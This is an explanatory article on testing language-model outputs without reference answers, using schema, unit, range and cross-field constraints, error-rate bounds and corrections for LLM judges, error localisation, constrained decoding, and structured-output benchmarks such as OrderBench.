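# Checking AI outputs without reference answers: schema, unit and range constraints as automatic tests

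## What can be checked when the right answer is unknown

Reference-free checks are automatic tests of a model's output that need no known correct answer. They use the output, the input, and general rules about form and content, for example that a required field must be present or that a total must match its parts. The more familiar test compares the output with a reference answer, a correct answer established beforehand, but there is usually no such answer when a language model works on new documents. National statistical offices have screened survey returns by general rules for decades, and hospital laboratories screen measurements in much the same way before releasing them.

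Suppose a hospital uses a language model to copy results from laboratory reports into a database. One report lists glucose at 5.4, sodium at 140, potassium at 4.5 and urea at 4.8, all in mmol/L (millimoles per litre, a unit of concentration), and a calculated osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles) of 290 mOsm/kg. This report is the source text, the document from which the model produces its output. The database accepts only records that fit a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values. For every test, the schema requires a name, a numeric value and a unit.

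### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982 for what she called non-testable programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already have. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed the 694 publications they had found on the subject from 1978 onward. They define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer, but acknowledge that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Testers use partial oracles instead.

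A program that computes the exponential function shows how a partial oracle works. A tester who doesn't know the value of e^0.3 still knows that e^0.3 × e^−0.3 must equal 1, and can run the program on both inputs and multiply the results. If the product differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. If the product is 1, the program may still be faulty, because one that returns 1 for every input also passes.

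Weyuker's description fits the hospital reasonably well, because nobody would need the model if a clerk had already typed in the glucose value. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) adds difficulties specific to language models. Two sentences can carry the same information in different words, so exact comparison fails even when a reference answer exists. Users rarely specify what they would accept as a good answer, and the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Commey recommends that developers keep a curated set of 50 to 200 cases with known answers or properties and rerun it whenever they change the prompt. This is sound advice for testing before release, but the set contains no answers for new reports that arrive afterwards.

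### What a check can draw on

Some checks need only the output. If a model extracts a glucose value of 5.4 from a medical report, a program can confirm that the record parses, that no required field is missing and that the value is a number, without using the report or any medical knowledge. If the program also has the report, it can check whether the report lists that value. Domain knowledge makes range checks possible, since no concentration can be negative and very few patients have a glucose above 30 mmol/L.

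Statisticians grade validation rules by how much information each one needs. *Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) places a range check on a single value at level 0, and rules that combine several variables, measured on several types of object at several times, at level 4. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025), a Eurostat methodology page, gives a more practical scale. It starts with the format of the file, then covers consistency within one dataset (total inhabitants equal male plus female inhabitants), with earlier periods, with other sources and finally with the data of other organisations. A single model output rarely comes with the information that the higher levels require. For example, checking a glucose value against the patient's previous one requires the hospital to supply that earlier value.

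Ordinary code can carry out most of these tests. For the rest, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model asked to assess another model's output. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses both in a proposed design for databases that process health records with language models. Code checks data types, permitted values, numerical ranges and lengths, and whether an extracted laboratory result appears exactly in the patient's record. A summary rewords the record, so a language model or a specialised fact-checking model assesses whether the two are consistent. An LLM judge also decides whether an extracted "medical history" is medical and not, say, the patient's social history.

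### Families of constraint

The rules fall into six families, set out here with an example for the laboratory record.

| Family | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and type | The value field is present and holds a number | Output |
| Allowed values | The test name is on the laboratory's list of tests | Output and the list |
| Unit | The unit of glucose is a unit of concentration | Output and domain knowledge |
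| Range | Glucose lies between 0 and 30 mmol/L | Output and domain knowledge |
| Relations between fields | The sample date does not come after the report date | Output and domain knowledge |
| Agreement with the source text | Value and unit match the glucose line of the report | Output and source text |

A schema mainly specifies an output's structure, data types and allowed values. An output has schema validity if it parses and matches the schema. Developers can ensure this in advance with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema as the model generates. The output can still be valid but wrong, meaning that it matches the schema but its content is incorrect.

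A unit error can be a mistake about the kind of quantity, such as a concentration given in a unit of weight, or a scale error, where the unit is of the right kind but the number is off by a factor of ten or more. De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus (2011), in *The editing of statistical data*, describe a scale error familiar to statistical offices, in which a firm reports its finances in euros on a form that requires thousands of euros.

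Relations between fields matter most when a record holds many connected numbers. According to de Waal and colleagues, annual business surveys typically have about a hundred variables and thirty or more equations that must balance, such as profit = turnover − total costs. If that equation fails, the record contains an error, but any of the three figures could be wrong. The laboratory report has one such relation. According to *Treatment of Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, British guidelines calculate osmolality as 2 × sodium + glucose + urea, all in mmol/L. For the hospital's patient, this gives 280 + 5.4 + 4.8 = 290.2, which agrees with the 290 on the report.

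### Logical and plausibility constraints

Every correct output must satisfy a logical constraint, so a violation proves an error. Correct outputs nearly always satisfy a plausibility constraint, so a violation makes an error likely but doesn't prove it. Statistical offices call these constraints hard and soft edits, respectively. Van der Loo and de Jonge describe the rule that a mother cannot be younger than her child as strictly logical, and a 5% limit on an economic sector's quarterly growth as based on past experience.

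Let G(a) mean that output a is correct and D(a) mean that the check accepts a. Barr and colleagues call a check complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that any output it rejects is wrong. Logical constraints are complete, but plausibility constraints are not, because they can reject correct outputs. A check is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that any output it accepts is correct. A few tasks allow a sound check without a reference answer. For example, anyone can verify a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. Copying a laboratory value from a report does not allow one, because nobody can tell from the number 5.4 alone whether it is the number in the report.

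Real rules are harder to sort into the two classes than the definitions suggest. Morente-Oria's companion page, *Definitions* (2025), states that a failed validation guarantees incorrect data. That is true only of hard edits, and the same page later classes values that fail soft edits as "suspicious". Foorthuis (2026), in *Data Quality Assessments*, gives the example of a rule that a person under 18 may not have a driving licence. The rule looks like a logical constraint in code, and a database will enforce it just as strictly, but in most American states a sixteen-year-old can hold a licence. Foorthuis makes the general point, when discussing anomaly detection, that the world may contain unusual instances that are correct.

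Plausibility rules are common in practice. *A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks* covers 11,026 checks from six health-data organisations, and almost half of them (49.6%) test whether values are plausible without regard to time. That category can also include limits nobody would dispute, such as a body weight above zero, so plausibility rules in the narrower sense may make up a smaller share. Laboratories take a second look at results that violate a rule. The system described in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* sends any such result to a specialist, with a note of which rule it violated.

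Two rates describe how well a check performs:

detection rate = wrong outputs flagged ÷ all wrong outputs

false alarm rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two mistakes that any fallible oracle can make. A miss is a wrong result that the tester believes has passed, and a false alarm is a correct result that the tester believes has failed. A logical constraint never raises a false alarm if its author has stated and coded it correctly, but it may catch anywhere from none to all of the wrong results. To measure how often a check makes either mistake, researchers need reference answers or seeded faults (errors planted on purpose) so that they know which outputs are right or wrong, even though the check will later run without them.

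### One glucose value through the checks

The table shows six possible outputs for the glucose line. Only the last is correct in both form and content.

| Output | Checks without the source text | Comparison with the glucose line |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4, unit field missing | Fails on structure | Incomplete |
| "5.4" mmol/L, number stored as text | Fails on type | Matches |
| 5.4 mmol | Fails on unit | Unit differs |
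| 54 mmol/L | Suspicious on range; contradicts the osmolality | Value differs |
| 4.5 mmol/L | Passes | Value differs |
| 97 mg/dL | Fails under a naive unit rule | Matches after conversion |

When the unit is missing, a program cannot tell whether 5.4 is a possible glucose value, so it cannot evaluate the range rule. Van der Loo and de Jonge suggest a third result for such cases, "not available", besides true and false. Software that counts an unevaluated rule as a pass will overstate how much it has checked.

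When the number is stored as text, the content is right and only the format is wrong. This is a real failure, since a program that expects a number may crash on a string, but it isn't evidence that the model misread the report. The unit "mmol" is a different kind of error, because millimoles measure an amount of substance and a blood glucose result is a concentration. A rule that only looks the unit up in a list of known units will accept "mmol", since it is a valid unit for other quantities.

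A glucose value of 54 mmol/L looks like 5.4 with the decimal point lost. It is far above the thresholds for diagnosing hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, which *Treatment of Diabetic Ketoacidosis (DKA)/Hyperglycemic Hyperosmolar State (HHS)* gives as 30 mmol/L in Britain and 33.3 in the United States. But patients have survived higher values. *Successful Management of Extreme Hyperglycemia (134 mmol/L) Secondary to Chronic Pancreatitis* (Robert, Habineza and colleagues, 2025) describes a comatose man of 50 with a glucose of 134 mmol/L who went home without neurological damage. *Beyond the Limits* (Iyer, Bricker and colleagues, 2025) reports another patient at 2375 mg/dL, or about 132 mmol/L. An upper limit that never rejects a real patient's result would therefore have to be above 134, and it would miss the 54. A limit of 30 would catch it but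 would occasionally reject a true result from a gravely ill patient.

Other fields can settle cases that the range rule cannot. With glucose at 54, the osmolality formula gives 338.8, but the record lists 290, so the values are inconsistent. This proves an error only because the laboratory calculated its figure with the same formula. If it had measured osmolality instead, the gap would only make the record less plausible. Where the hospital has a patient's earlier results, it can also mark a new result as doubtful if it differs too much from the last one. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* uses the term "change limits" for these thresholds.

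None of these checks catches the glucose value of 4.5. The model may have swapped two digits or read the potassium line by mistake, but the result is an unremarkable glucose value of the right type and in the right unit. The osmolality comes to 289.3, which passes a rule that allows a difference of 1 for rounding. Only a comparison with the glucose line in the source text exposes the error. A program that searches the whole report for the string "4.5" will find it next to potassium. Even a careful comparison shows only that the output matches the report, so if the laboratory had entered the wrong figure, a faithful copy would pass.

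The output of 97 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit) is correct but fails three checks. One millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams, so 1 mmol/L equals 18 mg/dL, the same factor that appears in the osmolality formula of *Clinical features and outcomes of hyperglycemic hyperosmolar syndrome*. Multiplying 5.4 by 18 gives 97.2, which matches the output. A naive rule that accepts only the string "mmol/L" rejects it, as does a range rule that ignores the unit, since 97 is above 30. A literal search of the report also finds no 97. All three failures occur because nobody converted the units before applying the rules, so they are weaker evidence of an error than they seem. After conversion, 97 ÷ 18 rounds to 5.4 and the output passes. If the hospital had told the model to return only mmol/L, the unit rule would be right to reject the record, though only for its format.

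## What a pass or a failure proves

Every correct output satisfies the logical constraints, so an output that violates one must be wrong. An output that passes, like the glucose value of 4.5 mmol/L, may still be wrong, because incorrect outputs can also satisfy the constraints.

### Violations as a lower bound on errors

Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 records through its logical constraints and 60 of them break a rule. All 60 are wrong. The other 940 may contain any number of further errors, so the error rate is at least 6%:

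share of outputs that violate a logical constraint ≤ error rate

The violation rate is a lower bound on the error rate, and computing it requires no reference answers. How close the two are depends on the rules. A rule that accepts everything gives a bound of zero. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) treats each labelled answer as a constraint and shows that the violation rate then equals the error rate. This doesn't help anyone who lacks the labels, but it means that comparing outputs with reference answers amounts to applying the strictest possible set of constraints.

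Some rules connect several outputs. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The model must then put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. If 60 out of 1,000 pairs of forecasts break the rule, at least 60 of the 2,000 forecasts are wrong, so the lower bound on the error rate is 3%, not 6%. The pairs must not share forecasts, because one wrong forecast could then make several pairs fail.

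The same paper shows how much a violation rate depends on the rule. It tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Swapping the two players' pieces should leave the rating unchanged, and across 400,000 positions from real games it moved by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns shouldn't change the rating either, but at least one of seven such changes moved it by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 artificial positions. A genetic algorithm that searched for bad positions found up to nine times as many violations as random sampling. The violations it found prove that errors exist, but their count is not a lower bound on the error rate in ordinary games, because the positions don't come from those games.

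A similar bound exists for mistakes that two models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of claims, one true and one false. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept the same claim and reject the other, they are either both right or both wrong. Their verdicts are the same in either case, so agreement between models, like passing a test, doesn't prove that they are right. In one of the paper's examples, counting without labels finds six shared errors and misses four. The paper also proves that no tighter lower bound is possible without labels.

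None of this applies to plausibility constraints. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact on data*, Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008) entered 6,446 Greek medical questionnaires into a database, flagged unusual values and checked each one against the paper original. Their filter flagged 416 ages, or 6.5% of the total, but only 11 were typing mistakes. A random check of 800 questionnaires found one wrong age, which suggests an error rate of about 0.1%. One mistake is too few for a precise estimate, but the true rate was clearly far below 6.5%.

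### Correcting for missed errors and false alarms

Someone who knows how often a set of checks goes wrong can do better than a bound. Let e be the error rate, f the share of outputs that the checks flag, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. Wrong outputs make up a share e of the total, and the checks flag a fraction d of them. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − e, and the checks flag a fraction a of those. Together:

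f = d × e + a × (1 − e)

Subtracting a from both sides gives f − a = (d − a) × e, and so, as long as d is greater than a:

e = (f − a) ÷ (d − a)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way and notes that it is undefined when d equals a, because the denominator is then zero. In that case the check flags correct outputs as often as wrong ones, so its results can't be used to estimate how many are wrong.

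Take checks that flag 6% of outputs, catch 30% of the wrong ones and raise a false alarm on 1% of the correct ones. The error rate is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ (0.30 − 0.01), or about 17%. For 10,000 outputs this gives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 517 | 1,207 | 1,724 |
| Correct | 83 | 8,193 | 8,276 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

A flag is good evidence of an error here, since 86% of the flagged outputs are wrong. But about 13% of the outputs that pass are wrong too (1,207 of 9,400). If the hospital threw out every flagged record, its error rate would fall from 17% to 13%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formulas for both shares. In the notation used here, the share of wrong outputs among those that pass is (1 − d) × e ÷ (1 − f).

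The flagged share can also exceed the error rate, which happens when false alarms outnumber missed errors. The two are equal in number when e = a ÷ (1 − d + a), which is an error rate of 1.4% for the checks above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to LLM judges. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so false alarms and missed errors are equal at an error rate of 25%. The judge's raw scores overstate a model's accuracy when it is below 75% and understate it when it is above 75%.

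Body weights in American veterans' health records are an extreme case. In *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations in electronic health record* (Wang, Belitskaya-Levy and colleagues, 2021), two statisticians reviewed the records of 100 patients by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 175 of 16,825 weights to be wrong, or about 1%. A rule that flagged weights far from the population average caught 28.0% of these but also flagged 12.9% of the correct ones. By the formula, it must have flagged about 13% of all weights, thirteen times the error rate.

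With exact values of d and a, the correction recovers the 1% error rate. But assuming a false alarm rate a of 12% gives an error rate of 6.6%, and assuming 13.5% gives a negative one. When errors are rare and false alarms are common, the formula needs an accurate estimate of a.

### Where the two rates come from

Neither rate can be estimated from the unlabelled outputs, so both must come from a labelled sample or from seeded faults. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also requires, in its statistical analysis of the estimator, that the labelled sample be independent of the outputs whose error rate is being estimated.

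Labelled samples are usually small, which makes the estimated error rate uncertain. Suppose the hospital estimated d from 100 wrong records and a from 100 correct ones before it checked the 10,000. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues, without their adjustments for small samples, then gives an error rate of 17%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. The 200 labelled records account for more than 95% of the variance, so checking another 10,000 unlabelled records would hardly narrow the margin. The formula also divides by (d − a)², so weak checks, where d is close to a, need far more labels than strong ones.

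A corrected rate can be meaningless when it is based on very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to test whether the titles a model recommends are in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Planting faults takes less work than labelling, but the resulting detection rate applies only to the faults planted. Woolley, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Is it time to stop sweeping data cleaning under the carpet?*, put errors into 1% of a large set of British body weights that others had already cleaned. Half of the errors were random numbers between 0.0001 and 500. The rest were familiar mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, pounds in place of kilograms or two swapped digits. Fixed limits of 10 to 250 kg, with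 a lower minimum for small children, caught 56% of the errors and flagged 0.04% of the correct weights.

That is twice the detection rate that Wang and colleagues found for weights, with almost no false alarms. Both the rules and the errors differed. Before they began, Wang and colleagues had removed every weight outside 40 to 1,000 pounds, including most of the gross errors that limits catch best. A team that plants mainly gross errors will get a high d, and if its model makes subtler errors, the corrected error rate will be too low.

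In both studies, comparing a value with the same person's other measurements worked much better. It caught 86% of the planted errors in the British data. In the veterans' records, it caught 75.4% of the wrong weights and 88.9% of the wrong heights, with false alarm rates of 0.3% and 1.6%. The veterans' figures may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since the reviewers had no true weights and presumably looked for the same jumps over time that the method detects.

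A detection rate also goes out of date when the model changes, because it is an average over the kinds of error the model makes. Suppose the checks catch nine in ten scale errors and one in ten errors where the model read the wrong line. If a quarter of the model's errors are scale errors, the detection rate d is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%. The hospital then installs a new model. Only one in twenty of its errors is a scale error, so d is 14%. If the flagged share falls from 6% to 2%, the old detection rate gives an error rate of 3.4%, but the true one is 7.7%. The new model is better than the old one, but it makes more than twice as many errors as this estimate suggests.

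Lee and colleagues' correction still works when the share of wrong answers changes between the labelled sample and the new data, provided the judge treats wrong and correct answers just as it did before. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether real judges meet this condition. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, marked biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference d − a was 0.53 for Qwen's answers and only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. A correction that used one set of rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, so the correction increased the error and made the wrong ranking look more certain. Fiedler recommends estimating the rates for each model separately and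 treating all corrected figures with caution where d − a is small.

### What a range can catch

For one family of checks, some arithmetic gives a rough detection rate before anyone labels anything. Range checks matter most for scale errors, since dimensional analysis, which compares kinds of unit, cannot see them. The width of a range is easiest to measure in decades, or factors of ten. A range from 1 to 1,000 is three decades wide, and in general:

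W = log₁₀(upper limit ÷ lower limit)

Suppose the true values are spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, so that as many lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. An error that multiplies a value by ten moves it up by one decade, and one that doubles it moves it up by 0.30. More generally, an error of k decades pushes a value past the upper limit only if the value was already in the top k decades of the range. These hold a share k/W of all values. If k is at least as large as W, every value leaves the range. Hence:

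probability of catching the error = min(1, k/W)

The same holds at the lower limit for errors that make a value too small. Four ranges show how quickly the protection weakens. *Predicting Flow Rate Escalation for Pediatric Patients on High Flow Nasal Cannula* used the heart-rate limits of 5 to 300 beats per minute to remove implausible readings from children's hospital data. The weight limits come from Woolley and colleagues and apply to people aged five and over.

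| Range | Width in decades | Tenfold errors caught | Doublings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, 30 to 220 | 0.87 | 100% | 35% |
| Body weight, 10 to 250 kg | 1.40 | 72% | 22% |
| Heart rate, 5 to 300 | 1.78 | 56% | 17% |
| Any range of three decades | 3.00 | 33% | 10% |

The 100% in the first row holds however the heart rates are distributed, because multiplying any value between 30 and 220 by ten puts it above the range. The other figures assume that values are spread evenly, which is rarely true of real measurements. A doubled heart rate exceeds 220 only if the true rate was above 110, so the check would catch no doublings on a ward of resting adults with rates between 60 and 100. For weights, the assumption understates the share of tenfold errors caught, because nearly every adult weighs more than 25 kg and would therefore exceed the limit of 250.

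A lower limit of zero doesn't catch positive values that are too small. If a glucose of 5.4 mmol/L is recorded as 54, the hospital's rule that glucose lies between 0 and 30 flags the error, but the rule accepts 0.54, which would be dangerously low.

Narrow ranges catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Mauri and colleagues flagged every height below 140 cm or above 195 cm. The upper limit is only about 1.4 times the lower (0.14 decades), so the check catches any error of 40% or more. It flagged 827 of the 6,446 people in the survey, but only 38 of those heights were typing mistakes.

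Limits need to come from clean data or outside knowledge, because errors in the data being checked can make the limits too wide. When Woolley and colleagues set limits at three standard deviations either side of the mean, using weights that contained their planted errors, the detection rate fell to 6%. The errors had raised the standard deviation from about 30 kg to more than 1,100 kg, so the upper limit was over three tonnes.

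### Which field is wrong

A violated rule usually involves several fields, and the violation doesn't show which of them are wrong. To narrow this down, Fellegi and Holt (1976, reprinted in full in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing*, 1994) propose changing the fewest fields that will let the record satisfy every rule. This preserves as much of the original data as possible. They also argue that if errors are comparatively rare, the smallest set is more likely to contain the fields that are wrong.

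Their example is a survey record for a person who is under 15, married, and the spouse of the head of the household. Under one rule, nobody under 15 can ever have been married, and under another, only a married person can be the head's spouse. The record breaks the age rule but satisfies the spouse rule. Changing marital status alone can't fix it, because "married" breaks the age rule and "single" breaks the spouse rule.

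The reason is that the two rules together imply a third, that nobody under 15 is the spouse of the head. Fellegi and Holt call this an implied edit. With the implied rule on the list, the record violates two rules, and age is the only field that appears in both. Changing the age to 15 or more repairs the record. Fellegi and Holt prove that, in general, once the list contains all the essential implied rules, a record can always be repaired by changing any set of fields that includes at least one from each violated rule.

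This guarantee does not hold without the implied rules. Massoli (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, stresses that a change that fixes a violation of one rule can make other rules apply. If a household reports a housing allowance larger than its housing costs, changing "received an allowance" from yes to no removes the contradiction, but the amount must then also be blank. Finding the smallest set of fields to change is also NP-hard for categorical data with general rules, so the computation can grow very quickly with the number of fields and rules. A single invoice or laboratory record is small enough that this does not matter.

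Suppose an invoice has two lines of €120 and €80, a net amount of €200, tax of €40 at a rate of 20%, and a total of €240. A model extracting these values swaps two digits in the total and returns €420. Three rules apply directly, and combining them gives more rules, three of which are shown in the table.

| Rule | Fields involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines add up to net | Both lines, net | Holds |
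| Tax is 20% of net | Net, tax | Holds |
| Net plus tax equals total | Net, tax, total | Violated |
| Implied: total is 1.2 × net | Net, total | Violated |
| Implied: total is 6 × tax | Tax, total | Violated |
| Implied: total is 1.2 × sum of lines | Both lines, total | Violated |

Only the total appears in every violated rule, so it is the only field that can be changed on its own to fix the invoice. The correct value, €240, follows from the rules. If the only rule were that net plus tax must equal the total, the error could be in any of those three fields. The R package errorlocate, which implements the method, chooses at random in such cases, according to its *Find errors in data*. Users can give more weight to fields they trust, so that the package favors changing the others.

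The argument from rarity is weaker when errors have a common cause. Suppose the model reads the tax and the total from a neighbouring invoice and returns €50 and €300, alongside the correct net amount of €200. If the record contains only these three figures, changing the net amount to €250 satisfies every rule. The method would therefore alter the only correct figure and leave both errors in place. The two invoice lines prevent this because they confirm the €200, but they don't identify the correct repair. Three repairs now need two changes each. One corrects the tax and the total, and the other two raise the net amount and one of the lines.

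*A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* counts edit operations instead of fields. An operation can affect several fields at once, so a method of this kind could treat two swapped figures as one mistake, but someone must still list the likely operations beforehand. As Massoli points out, a repaired record is only consistent, so the accuracy of the new values needs a separate assessment. For a model's output, rereading the source text for the suspect fields is usually safer than overwriting them automatically.

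Two errors can also cancel. If the model returns €130 and €70 for the two lines, they still add up to €200. The tax and the total are correct, and every rule in the table holds, as does any rule that follows from them. The record passes, so the method has no failure to locate. Another rule linking the fields would expose the mistake. If the first line is for 12 items at €10 each and the schema includes quantity and unit price, a rule that multiplies them gives €120, and the €130 fails.

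## Benchmarks that score validity and correctness separately

Developers usually put their first rules into a schema, since ordinary software can then test every record against them. Several recent benchmarks have reference answers and score each output twice, once for schema validity and once for content, so readers can see how many outputs are valid but wrong.

### How a validator applies a schema

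Developers often ask models for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, and describe the permitted records in a language called JSON Schema. The hospital's schema for a glucose result might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["test", "value", "unit"],
  "properties": {
    "test":  {"enum": ["glucose"]},
    "value": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 30},
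    "unit":  {"enum": ["mmol/L"]},
    "date":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"}
  }
}
```

A validator first parses the output and rejects it if it isn't JSON. It then checks that the record is an object (a set of named fields) and contains every required field. Next it applies each field's rules. "Type" sets the kind of value, "enum" (short for enumeration) lists the allowed values, "minimum" and "maximum" set bounds, and "pattern" sets the format of a text, here a date written in digits and hyphens. The record is valid only if it satisfies every rule.

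*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines these keywords in ways that leave easy-to-miss gaps. Bounds apply only to numbers, so without the "type" rule the text "54" would pass a maximum of 30. A field listed under "properties" is optional unless it also appears under "required", so this schema accepts a record with no date. A pattern can match any part of a text unless it has anchors at both ends, so "mol/L" accepts both mmol/L and µmol/L, which differ by a factor of a thousand. The date pattern above has both anchors but still accepts 2026-19-45. The "format" keyword can require a real date, but validators don't enforce it by default.

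Even a carefully written schema has other limits. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for a future standard, allows a validator's verdict to depend only on the schema and the record, not on the laboratory report. A schema can apply rules conditionally, for example a maximum of 30 if the unit is mmol/L and 540 if it is mg/dL, which would stop the false alarm on 97 mg/dL. But it can't calculate osmolality from three other fields or compare a total with its parts, so those rules need ordinary code.

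### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

A validator tests a finished output, whereas constrained decoding applies the schema while the model writes. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes constrained decoding as a loop. A language model generates text in tokens, short pieces such as a word, a digit or a bracket. Before each token, the decoder works out from the text so far which tokens the schema permits. The model scores every token, and the decoder discards the forbidden ones and picks the next token from the rest. It adds this token to the text and repeats the process until it picks the token that marks the end.

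Suppose the model has just written the field name "value". It gives a probability of 50% to a quotation mark, which would start a string, 30% to the digit 5 and 20% to the digit 4. The schema requires a number, so the decoder discards the quotation mark, and the other two probabilities rise to 60% and 40%. This prevents the type error, but the correct digit, 5, is still one and a half times as likely as the wrong one, as before.

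If the decoder enforces the whole schema, every finished output passes, so passing carries no information about content. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are both zero, so neither the lower bound nor the correction formula is useful. The error rate among outputs that pass is the model's error rate.

The same happens to any single rule that a developer moves from the validator into the decoder. Suppose a model is about to write 54 for a glucose of 5.4. A validator with a maximum of 30 rejects the record, and someone can look at the report. A decoder with the same maximum blocks the 4 after the 5, and the model may then write 5, 5.4 or 5.9. All three pass, so nobody learns that anything went wrong. If a patient's glucose really is 54, the decoder cannot produce the correct record. Plausibility limits are therefore safer as tests after generation than as rules during it.

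Blocking a token can even create a scale error. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to answer "89,000" instead of the required 89000. The decoder blocks the comma, and the model, forced into a less likely continuation, writes 890000.

Validators remain useful after constrained decoding because the software that enforces schemas is imperfect. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 test categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. OpenAI's commercial service accepted only 9% of a set of real schemas with 100 to 500 fields each, but its outputs for those it accepted were valid. These results date from early 2025, and the engines have presumably improved since.

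### Restaurant orders

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a benchmark based on a restaurant menu with seven items. Each of its 300 cases pairs a customer's request with the correct order, and code generates both from templates. Some requests are simple. Others ask for something the restaurant doesn't sell or conflict with the customer's allergy or diet, and the model should then reject the order or ask a question. Li ran four open models on every case twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls.

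| Model | Schema | Valid | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | In prompt | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | In prompt | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | In prompt | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | In prompt | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

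An unsafe acceptance occurs when a model accepts an order that the kitchen must not make. For example, Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Gemma made this mistake in 125 of the 300 cases (41.7%), and all 125 outputs matched the schema. Only 150 of the 300 cases belong to categories where any model made an unsafe acceptance.

Validation caught 8% of Gemma's wrong orders and at most 46% of Llama's when the schema was only in the prompt, and none when the schema was enforced. However, enforcement significantly reduced unsafe acceptances for both models. The differences for GPT-OSS and Qwen were too small to distinguish from chance.

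The correctness scores are harsh because an order counts as correct only if every item, size, addition and dietary note matches exactly. Even leaving out a default size is a failure. Unsafe acceptances are a better guide to harm, and many of them would also fail a reference-free check against the menu. For example, Qwen accepted an order for a classic burger with pineapple, which isn't on the list of additions. If the model had recorded the customer's allergy in the order, code could also compare it with each dish's allergens.

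A menu check would miss other mistakes. One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen ordered both with avocado. The restaurant sells that, so the error can be found only by comparing the order with what the customer said. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer when a check fails instead of repairing the order automatically.

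### Small models and a meeting that is too long

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked whether enforcing a schema also changes the answers. The main experiment gave three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 short problems each, including sums, logic puzzles and tracking who holds an object. The enforced schema had room only for the answer. Ray's published rates divide the outputs as follows:

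| | Schema in prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, answer right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid, answer wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid, answer right | 7.7% | 0% |
| Invalid, answer wrong | 30.8% | 0% |

Validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, and the share of valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Nearly all of the additional valid but wrong outputs replaced invalid ones. The share of usable answers, both valid and right, hardly changed. But the total share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0% if we include those in broken JSON that a more tolerant parser might have recovered.

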